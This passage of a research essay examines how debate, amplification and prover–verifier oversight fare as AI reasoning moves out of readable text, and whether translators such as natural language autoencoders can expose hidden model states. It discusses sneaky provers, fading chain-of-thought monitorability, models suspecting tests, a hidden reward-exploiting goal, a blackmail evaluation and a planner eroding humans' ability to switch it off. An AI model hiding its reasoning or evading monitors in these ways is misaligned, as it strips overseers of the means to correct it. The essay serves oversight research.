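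This does no harm in arithmetic, where the verifier can check every step however the model reached its answer. It matters more for advice. Suppose a model recommends signing a contract, citing the fair price and realistic delivery dates, but would not have done so without an approving remark from the client. If both stated reasons are true, a verifier that checks them will find nothing wrong. Readable reasoning might have revealed the remark's influence, although Astra's reasoning sometimes omitted such influences.

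### How serious is the loss?

One view is that the protocols lose nothing essential if models stop reasoning in readable text. Their designers deliberately left the private computation unrestricted, and reading a model's thoughts was a later convenience that even its advocates describe as imperfect. A legible solution is supposed to let a judge rely on the argument alone, so the judge should not need to see the private reasoning before trusting it.

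Others think readable reasoning makes an unfinished method safe to try. Debate has mixed results with AI judges, and in the small pilot study with sneaky provers, people became worse at spotting errors. While judges remain this fallible, developers need other evidence about what a system is doing. Pachocki calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods still work in new situations. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what happened when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

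How much the debaters' private reasoning matters depends on the question. It doesn't matter if a dispute ends with something the judge can measure, such as the length of a tunnel. But the transcripts can't show whether the debaters competed honestly during training, because that is a question about the systems themselves. A safety case for debate needs answers to both kinds of question, so the worried view is more persuasive for the next few years, when developers would be running these protocols with judges they can't yet trust.

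### Will reasoning move out of text altogether?

Developers have commercial reasons to let models stop reasoning in readable text. Shorter outputs cost less to serve, and Baherwani and colleagues point out that performance without a chain of thought is a standard benchmark criterion. Hidden computation also makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on the reasoning. If one company gains an advantage from latent reasoning, others will find it difficult to avoid adopting it.

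There are also technical reasons to keep models reasoning in words. During pre-training, an ordinary transformer can process every token of a document at once because the whole text is already available. A model that feeds its own vectors back in as input must compute them one at a time, which slows training on large amounts of text. Written reasoning also lets a model build on methods that people have written down, and it already gives the model as many steps as it needs.

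Training doesn't always improve unwritten reasoning either. Baherwani and colleagues tried to increase the benefit of filler tokens in an open model, Qwen3-235B, but neither supervised training nor reinforcement learning produced a lasting gain. This result covers one model and one unusual kind of latent reasoning, so it is weak evidence about Coconut or recurrent depth.

A developer that made its models' reasoning unreadable would also lose a tool it uses every day and find its own mistakes harder to diagnose. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning in all internal work that involves tools, and relies on readable reasoning to study how training changes a model's behaviour. This gives developers a selfish reason for caution, but that reason is weaker against a gradual decline than against a sudden change, because each generation can be slightly harder to read than the last without any one release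 looking like the point at which to stop.

A complete move to vectors therefore seems less likely in the near term than a continued mixture, in which models write out only the reasoning they can't do internally, and that portion shrinks. AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews, similarly warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened. By December, according to 凤凰网, AISI still considered monitoring useful but saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

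### What developers have promised

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations published the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025). It describes readable reasoning as a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki was a co-author and that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report this to the EU's AI Office.

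OpenAI's most specific promise is that it tries to train models by rewarding results without grading the chain of thought, so that they have no direct incentive to make their reasoning look good. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect it from pressure to look good. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later reaffirmed its commitment not to optimise chains of thought directly.

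OpenAI appears to have kept this promise with Astra. The company says it is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning, yet monitorability still fell. The rule against direct grading removes one cause of unreadable reasoning but does not address another, better pre-training. The rule is also becoming harder to apply, because a model's message to another AI system can be both part of its reasoning and something developers need to supervise.

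Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, suggest a more active remedy. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought C for being informative about the model's output Y, as measured by their mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left afterwards. Empty reasoning scores zero because it leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three.

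The method optimises the chain of thought directly, which OpenAI has promised not to do. However, it avoids training the model against a monitor, since that could teach the model to fool the monitor. A private code could in principle score as well as clear English, because the formula measures information and not readability. The results so far are encouraging enough to question whether a strict rule against optimising the reasoning directly is still the best way to preserve it.

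OpenAI's newest commitment, in the Astra system card, is that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". The card gives no figure for the limit and allows an exception if OpenAI finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. It also mentions monitoring a model's activations as a possible substitute for reading its reasoning. The commitment therefore allows OpenAI's models to stop reasoning in human language, as long as OpenAI keeps some means of checking them.

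Developers have less need to promise that models will keep answering in words, because customers pay for answers they can read. Customers don't pay for readable messages between AI systems. If agents do more of their work for one another, the commercial pressure for efficiency will apply to these messages, which are the kind an amplification judge has to read.

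## What is left of each protocol if the system has no language at all?

Some AI systems produce no sentences at any stage, unlike a model with latent reasoning, which still produces sentences for the judge. Each protocol loses something different when it supervises a system without language. Debate can still work if each side can simulate the results of its plan for the judge and the judge trusts the simulation. A prover–verifier game can train a machine to check plans, but it doesn't teach people to check them. Amplification loses the most, because a person can ask the system only the questions its designers foresaw.

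### Systems that never needed words

AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other board games, is one candidate for a system with no language. Its neural network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win, and a search program uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. The user gets a move, an estimate of who will win and a tree of further moves. The rules of the game determine how each move changes the board, but nothing in the output explains the move's purpose.

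Some of AlphaZero's knowledge is familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, a 2022 study by McGrath and colleagues, recovered many human chess concepts from the network's activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person.

World models are a more general candidate. A world model predicts how a situation will change after an action. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, favours a type called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It has two main parts:

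sₜ = E(xₜ) and ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

The encoder E turns an observation xₜ, such as a camera image, into a vector sₜ. The predictor P predicts the next vector from sₜ and a possible action aₜ. A program plans by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to the vector for a desired state.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun argues that models can't predict every detail of a video, so they should learn which details to discard. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and ignores the positions of individual molecules. He also thinks a search for solutions "should not be performed in token space or language", but in the abstract space where the model makes its predictions. The abstract of his 2022 position paper, which Benzon reproduces in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes agents that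 reason and plan, and it doesn't mention language.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, is betting $1.03 billion on this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). JEPA systems are still narrow. *LeWorldModel* (2026) learned to control simple environments from raw images, but could plan only over short horizons. In *LeWAM* (October 2026), Fu, Siebert and colleagues trained one model to propose actions and predict their results, and tested it on goals up to 100 steps away. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the architecture to driving.

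Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form inside a network trained on enough video, simulations and other data besides text. A system with that kind of world model would probably also have language, but one built with LeCun's approach might not.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a third kind of system, which would learn roughly as a brain does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds a model of the world and makes plans. A steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem and directs it towards some outcomes and away from others. In an AI version, programmers would write the learning algorithm, and the system would build its world model from experience.

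Nobody would label the concepts in that model. Byrnes compares grading such a system's thoughts to judging how well Magnus Carlsen is playing chess from a list of the connections in his brain during the game. He also expects the system to keep learning while in use, so a dictionary of its concepts would go out of date. A brain-like system could learn to speak, as people do, but its concepts would not have to come from words.

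### A planner that only sends switching commands

Suppose an AI system schedules a regional power grid. It receives the state of the grid and a demand forecast, and outputs only switching commands, each consisting of a device number, a setting and a time. One day it orders a healthy power line disconnected just before the evening peak.

Electricity spreads across all available paths, so closing one path can relieve another that is near its limit. Closing it could also be the first step towards a blackout. The engineer on duty has to decide whether to allow it.

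**Debate.** For systems that act, Irving and colleagues propose holding one debate per action during training. Here, a rival copy of the planner could counter with a plan to keep the line and start a gas plant, or choose a failure for the simulator to test. The invented results below show how this might go.

| Simulated evening | Disconnect the line | Keep the line, start the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
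| Everything goes as forecast | No outage, costs $1.9 million | No outage, costs $2.0 million |
| A large generator fails at 18:40 | 40,000 homes lose power for an hour | No outage, costs $2.1 million |

The engineer can compare these outcomes without knowing how either copy found its plan. As in the Go debates, each side answers the other with moves, so the original planner might reply with commands that reconnect the line four minutes after the failure and reduce the outage to 2,000 homes.

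A strong rival can save a lot of searching. A grid with 5,000 components has about 20.8 billion combinations of three that could fail together. Testing them all at one simulation a second would take about 660 years, while the rival has to name only one that breaks the plan. But every plan will break if enough components fail, so someone has to decide which failures are likely enough to count.

The engineer also has to trust the simulator. If it ignores ice on power lines, a debater that could speak might point this out, but a copy that can submit only plans and failures cannot report that the simulator is wrong. Both copies trained in the same simulator, so they may also fail to account for ice. Engineers can compare the simulator with past records, but a planner looking for unusually cheap solutions may push the grid into states for which there are no records.

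Even a perfect simulator shows only what its designers chose to measure. Suppose each night's plan leaves the grid slightly harder for people to run by hand, until they can't safely switch the planner off. The simulator would show low costs and few outages throughout. The engineer could detect the problem by simulating a night without the planner, but neither copy could suggest that test.

**Amplification.** The engineer would like to ask subquestions, such as which lines will be close to their limits at 18:00 and whether the town to the north has another source of power. The planner cannot take either question as input. The engineer could give it a smaller problem, such as the northern half of the grid, and see which commands it sends. But those commands come without reasons, and a plan that suits the northern half may overload a line to the south.

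Christiano and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their symbolic amplification experiments by supplying both a notation for subquestions and a rule for splitting them. Engineers could do the same for parts of the grid problem, but the rule would then replace the person's judgement about how to combine the answers, and amplification gets its goal from that judgement.

The designers could also train the planner to predict quantities that people understand, such as the load on every line and the number of homes without power. This would help with Byrnes's problem too, because people could check these predictions against events without reading the system's concepts. An engineer could ask what would happen to line 12 if line 14 were disconnected. The list of quantities would still be fixed in advance, so the engineer couldn't use it to investigate a danger the designers never considered.

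In a **prover–verifier game**, the planner could send a string of numbers with each plan as a certificate of safety. A smaller network, the verifier, would learn to accept certificates for safe plans, while a sneaky planner tried to get dangerous ones accepted. The numbers might come to mark the line most likely to overload, which the verifier could then check carefully. The prover in Anil and colleagues' experiment similarly learned to send the position of a plus sign.

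The engineer would see only the verifier's score. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people became better at checking solutions because they, like the small verifier, could read the solutions. The grid verifier may become just as skilled, but the engineer can't learn anything from certificates in a code that only the two networks share.

Engineers could instead specify the format themselves. A certificate might list the predicted flow on every line, and an ordinary program could check that the flows obey the laws of physics and stay within safe limits. This check is reliable for the limits engineers have written down, but it would not detect the growing dependence on the planner.

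### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn from a system without language by studying what it does. The best evidence comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network and taught them to four grandmasters without naming or describing them.

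They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines its search had rejected, and solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ holds the activations at step t of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ holds those at the same step of a rejected line. The vector v therefore represents a concept that is at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero. The inequality is reversed for concepts that AlphaZero plays to avoid, such as losing a piece.

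This produced many candidates, and most were useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down in three ways:

- They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
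- They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the vector better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

The earlier versions of AlphaZero, used as students, learned quickly from well-chosen examples. After 50 passes through a small set, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play training. Random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

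The human participants were among the strongest players in the world. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept alone, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried about four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

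| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour helps because the pawn's advance exposes the opponent's king. In one continuation, this makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen, which would otherwise lose the game. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained why the pawn's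 position mattered.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants, and some puzzles may have been easier than others. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, and there was no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions.

The reported precision also looks too high. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts equally. At 0.3, the gain would still be statistically significant, but the evidence would be considerably weaker than at 0.12.

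### Does learning a concept make someone a judge?

The experiment tested whether grandmasters could find AlphaZero's move. A judge must instead decide whether a proposed plan is good, including when the system proposing it is mistaken or deceptive. None of the puzzles required a grandmaster to reject a tempting but flawed plan.

A player can find AlphaZero's move without judging it the way AlphaZero does. Schut and colleagues found that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose something else. In one case, AlphaZero pushed a pawn instead of trying to win back lost material. A grandmaster considered the same move but rejected it because the opponent's rook could then protect the extra material. AlphaZero's search treated the rook as badly placed there.

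Some evidence points the other way. The grandmaster who explained the bishop's detour could judge the idea after seeing where it led, without having found it, which is closer to what a debate judge does. But the continuation came from AlphaZero, whose training did not reward misleading people. A system trained to win approval could get a bad plan approved by choosing examples in which similar plans happened to work.

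A better test would ask grandmasters to pick the better plan from pairs, each with one plan from AlphaZero and one from a weaker version of it. The weaker version's plan would look attractive but fail several moves later. One group would take the test before and after studying the concept, and a comparison group would take it before and after studying unrelated AlphaZero positions for the same length of time. If the first group improved more, the training would have taught people to judge with the concept as well as imitate it.

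Even a good result would be hard to extend to the power grid. Chess players and AlphaZero share a complete set of rules, and the outcome of a game is undisputed. Twelve examples might teach an engineer to predict when the planner will disconnect a healthy line. To judge whether it should disconnect the line, the engineer would also need reliable information about what happened afterwards, including effects that took months to appear.

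Schut and colleagues suggest letting people play their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. People could then ask "why not this move?" without words, which may be the closest thing to a subquestion that a game-playing system can answer. The grid engineer could similarly submit an alternative plan in the simulator and watch how the planner exploits or repairs it. The method works only for questions that a person can express as a move.

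### Would a dangerous general system have language?

Some people think a wordless system could never be general enough to need these protocols. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) treats communication as a fundamental property of an intelligent machine, and proposes teaching the machine basic natural language before more complex interactions with people. The argument also applies to dangerous systems. People have written down much of what they know about chemistry, software and institutions, so a system that can't read has to rediscover it. A system that wants to gain power in human society will also find it useful to persuade, hire or deceive people.

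Progress so far supports this view. The systems that now prove famous conjectures and write most of the leading laboratories' code are language models, while systems without language play games or control vehicles and robots. LeCun told a conference in July that he considers language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The mathematical results of the following autumn make his view harder to believe, at least for work that people can write down.

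The opposing view is that a system could learn language as one more skill, only loosely connected to its plans. LeCun points out that animals can be very intelligent without language, and says people also search for solutions in an abstract space instead of in words. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that symbols can't fully represent many problems in the physical world. A robot might learn to balance from experience and to talk from a separate set of examples, and its sentences about balancing might draw much more on those examples than on its experience.

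LeCun does not present this as a reason for alarm. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with AI agents resulted from bad design and were "totally preventable". In his conversation with Manyika, he said he expects people to direct AI systems as a boss directs research assistants. People would need some way to give instructions and discuss results, so even LeCun's future systems would probably need to communicate in language or something close to it.

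The two views are compatible. A general system will probably have language because language is so useful, but its sentences may not reflect how it plans. A system also doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. The grid planner could black out a region even though it has no language, so engineers would need to supervise it whichever view is right.

If language is central to general intelligence, the protocols can still use their usual messages with the most capable systems. Wordless systems would mostly be specialists, and developers could often supervise them with simulations and fixed safety limits. A language model might operate the grid planner as a tool and debate the planner's commands with another language model. The two models could question the simulator or suggest testing the grid without the planner, but they would still have to work out the planner's reasons from its behaviour,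 as the engineer does.

If language is a skill only loosely connected to the rest of the system, the protocols will appear to work normally, but their messages will contain less of the system's information. A debater may fail to mention a flaw that its planning system has detected, because the part that writes sentences has no access to it. In amplification, a subanswer may sound reasonable but have little to do with how the system would solve the problem. A prover–verifier game is less affected where the verifier can check every step of the written solution, as in arithmetic.

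To measure how closely a grid planner's words match its plans, developers could take a planner that had learned to speak, give it 100 new situations, and ask it to predict in words which lines it would disconnect. They could then compare the predictions with its commands. If another language model that had seen only the planner's past commands could predict the new ones just as well, the planner's words would give the judge no special access to its plans. A planner that can't speak would need a separate translator before anyone could run this test.

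## Can a translator give a judge access to a system that does not think in words?

Translators can recover some of what a neural network holds in its internal states, including information that never appears in its output. In recent experiments they have revealed secret words, half-finished sums and signs that a model represented its situation as a possible test. Their translations also contain false claims, which the measures researchers use to train translators often fail to detect. A judge can use a translation as a lead, but can't yet rely on it to explain why a system did something. Almost all the evidence comes from language models, so it probably overstates how well translators would work on systems like the grid planner.

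### Two cars at a crossing

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) trained pairs of AI agents to drive two cars across an intersection without colliding. Neither agent can see the other's car, so they send each other vectors of 64 numbers and learn during training what to send. A pair could succeed by constantly reporting their positions or by signalling only when they enter and leave the crossing, and an observer who sees only the numbers can't tell which method a pair is using.

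A translator between French and English can learn from texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for the agents' code, and nobody speaks it. Pairing the agents' messages with what people say in the same situations isn't enough, because a person might choose to say something different. Andreas and colleagues therefore treat an agent's vector and a human phrase as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

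Let xₐ be what the speaker observes, x_b what the listener observes and z the message. The listener's belief is a probability for each possible xₐ:

β(z, x_b) = p(xₐ | z, x_b).

Bayes' rule gives this belief from how often the speaker sends z in each situation. The mismatch between a vector z and a phrase z′ is then

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ].

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. E averages over the situations in which the two messages are likely to occur. The translator picks the phrase with the smallest q.

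Suppose a vector leaves the listener 90% sure that the other car is north of the crossing and 10% sure that it is south. The phrase "I'm north" leaves the listener 80% sure of north, and "going now" leaves the listener 50% sure. The mismatch is about 0.04 for the first phrase and 0.37 for the second, so the translator chooses "I'm north".

Andreas and colleagues also prove that a listener can safely act on a good translation. Their proof covers a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. If the mismatch is at most D, a listener who chooses the best action given the translation earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than one who understands the original. For "I'm north", the average loss is at most about 0.27.

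The proof shows that a mismatch of D can shift the listener's probabilities by at most √(D/2) on average, which changes the expected reward of any action by no more than the same amount. The proof applies this bound twice, once to replace the original beliefs with the translated ones and once to return, which gives 2√(D/2) = √(2D). The result guarantees nothing once D reaches 0.5.

A translator could try to get the listener to act correctly rather than believe correctly, but the two goals can conflict. Imagine a language with only two words for shapes, "few" for those with few sides and "many" for the rest. The listener must pull one lever for a large shape and another for a small one, and the target is a large hexagon. "Many" is the more accurate translation, but it also describes a small shape, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. With "few", the listener pulls the right lever but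 wrongly believes the hexagon has few sides. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

In games about identifying colours and birds, belief matching beat both random phrases and the more conventional method of picking the phrase most likely to go with the vector. The driving game was harder. In one test, a listener received a message and guessed which of two situations the speaker had been in. A simple model that agreed with real people 77% of the time stood in for the human listener.

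| Message | Listener | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's vector | Another agent | 85% |
| Person's phrase | Simulated human | 77% |
| Agent's vector, translated by belief matching | Simulated human | 57% |
| Agent's vector, translated by the conventional method | Simulated human | 45% |

Guessing at random would give 50%, so most of the information in the vectors did not reach the simulated human. This may be partly because the translator could only choose among phrases people had used in about 400 recorded games. If the agents report something that human drivers never mention, the translator still has to pick the nearest phrase.

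To use the method, researchers also need to know how often the agent sends each message in each situation. They can estimate this for two cars at a crossing, but a contract negotiation has far too many possible situations. And the method only matches beliefs about what the speaker observes, not what the speaker intends.

### From a state to a sentence and back

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, replace the listener's beliefs with a test that needs no list of situations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, describes a round trip from an internal state to text and back. In the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, set it up as follows:

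1. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h from one layer of a language model and writes a description z.
2. The reconstructor reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the two vectors. The reconstructor learns to predict h, and the verbalizer earns more reward when the distance is smaller.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by dividing the average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 means no improvement over that guess, and a score of 1 is perfect. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

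This objective doesn't require z to be readable. The readability comes from the starting point, as it partly did for Kirchner and colleagues' provers. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the language model and are then trained on pairs, each consisting of the model's activation after reading a passage and Claude Opus 4.5's summary of that passage. In early experiments without this training, some verbalizers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, which suggests that the two halves were not using a private code.

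The NLA's descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

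Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited the descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Claude was completing a couplet, the description of its state at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match. In another test, Claude had learned from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often.

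The NLAs also detected signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. They flagged this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned it in writing. They also flagged two ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. But on one evaluation, where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the NLAs detected the suspicion less often than Claude wrote it down. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

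Researchers can test a translator more firmly by planting a secret in a model, because they then know the right answer. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that had been trained to conceal a secret word, translated the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an NLA to an AI agent investigating a model whose hidden aim was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The agent could discover this aim without seeing the model's training data. Success depended on the layer, though, as NLAs at a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the aim behind them.

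NLA descriptions also contain false claims at a substantial rate, and training doesn't reduce it. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA produced a description that named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A reader can check claims about a passage against the passage itself, but claims about what the model is planning are much harder to check.

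### Does a good reconstruction explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description that lists the apologetic words that activate a state and then says the state's purpose is to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. An overseer wants to know the purpose, but a false account of it would score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to a vector equally close to the original.

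An experiment from the same month, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), supports part of this argument. It used a reconstructor to choose between two descriptions by selecting the one that produced a vector closer to the real activation. This method identified the correct description in all 320 comparisons when the rival came from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the rival was the same description with a single claim made false. The standard error for the second result was 6.7 percentage points, so it is not clearly better than chance.

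A human judge would probably do worse, since the reconstructor could compare the descriptions with the original activation. The experiment used only one released NLA and 35 cases of this kind. It also treated the NLA's own description as correct, although such descriptions often contain errors. All the false claims were about the conversation, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's plans.

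The result is still discouraging for oversight. Two debaters arguing over a contract may agree on everything except whether a system regarded one clause as harmful. A translation can't settle their dispute if it reliably shows that the system was thinking about the clause but not whether it considered the clause harmful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They warn that nothing in the training forces descriptions to be faithful, and recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses by other means. Šekrst and Geld object that the other means are missing where they matter most, because nobody can look up whether a deployed model has a hidden goal.

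The editing experiments are the best answer to the criticism so far. Claude gave more odd numbers after "reward" was changed to "penalty" in the description, so the description passed a test that it could have failed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pick out a state that influences the model's choice, but point out that this state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or merely a disposition towards certain outputs. This ambiguity matters less to a judge who needs to predict what the model will do than to a theory of what the model believes. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest routinely using such edits to check claims about a state's purpose.

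Other researchers are trying to improve the translators or the models they translate. Denamganaï proposes training NLAs to prefer true descriptions over close rivals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on facts that a model may have worked out but wouldn't normally state, such as which of nine native languages the writer of an English essay speaks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) flips single claims, measures how much worse reconstruction gets, and describes cases in which reconstruction depends on the wording of false claims. It proposes training the model so that its states are easier to decode. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes translating the change between two layers instead of a single state, which would come closer to describing what the model does.

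### Can anyone read latent reasoning?

Coconut's latent reasoning produces a series of vectors that a translator could try to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and a similar method, CODI, in small language models. For each latent vector, they listed the ten words or numbers in the model's vocabulary whose vectors were closest to it.

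In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in that order, each at the top of the list for one of the vectors, with other vectors in between.

On the arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete expected solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers and 24% to 36% of wrong ones, depending on the model. Solutions taken at random from other problems appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the length of the lists does not explain the matches. In these figures, numbers given in the question can count as part of the solution. Without them, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held the results of steps rather than the numbers used in them.

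Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested steps without knowing the expected solution. If a vector holds the time spent on crosswords, changing three crosswords to six should change the number it holds from 30 to 60. They made three such changes for each step. In the best model, they could confirm a full solution for 93% of correct answers when they required at least one of the three changes to work, and for 67% when they required all three.

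These models learned from written solutions before they reasoned in vectors, which may be why their steps resemble written ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect their methods to work less well on models that learn latent reasoning without that background, and they don't claim that the models use the decoded steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when they skipped all latent reasoning.

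In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more confident that latent steps matter. They found that a simple linear map could turn latent vectors into close approximations of the states a model passes through when it writes its reasoning out. But removing all the latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, while a small adjustment designed to favour the correct answer changed 24.1%. Moving the latent steps from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% for written reasoning. So the vectors can influence the answer, but the model often reaches the same answer without them.

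The clearest evidence that latent steps can be idle comes from chess. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) first trained a language model to explain and choose moves in words, then to replace part of the explanation with four latent vectors. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Kshirsagar tested the model on 100 positions with the vectors replaced by other content, both before and after the reinforcement learning.

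| Content of the latent steps | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| The same fixed vector for every position | 48% | 58% |
| Random noise of a similar size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the steps removed | 44% | 57% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model's own vectors scored 58% in this run instead of 61% because of small variations in the computation. A fixed vector or noise worked as well as the model's own vectors. Zeros probably caused a collapse because the model had never received such an input. Kshirsagar concludes that training with latent steps improved the model's weights, and that the model doesn't use the steps as a scratchpad during play.

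This model found the best move only about 10% of the time, so the experiment can't show how a strong system would use latent steps. It does show that a translation can be accurate and still useless. A translator might correctly report that one of these vectors represents a threat to the queen, even though the model would have made the same move without that vector. Before translating a state, developers should check that the system's output depends on it.

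### Training a model to explain its own steps

Developers can also make translation part of the original training. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a single model both to reach the right answer by latent reasoning and to turn the latent steps back into a written explanation without seeing the question again. Training on the explanation forces the latent steps to carry enough information to explain the solution.

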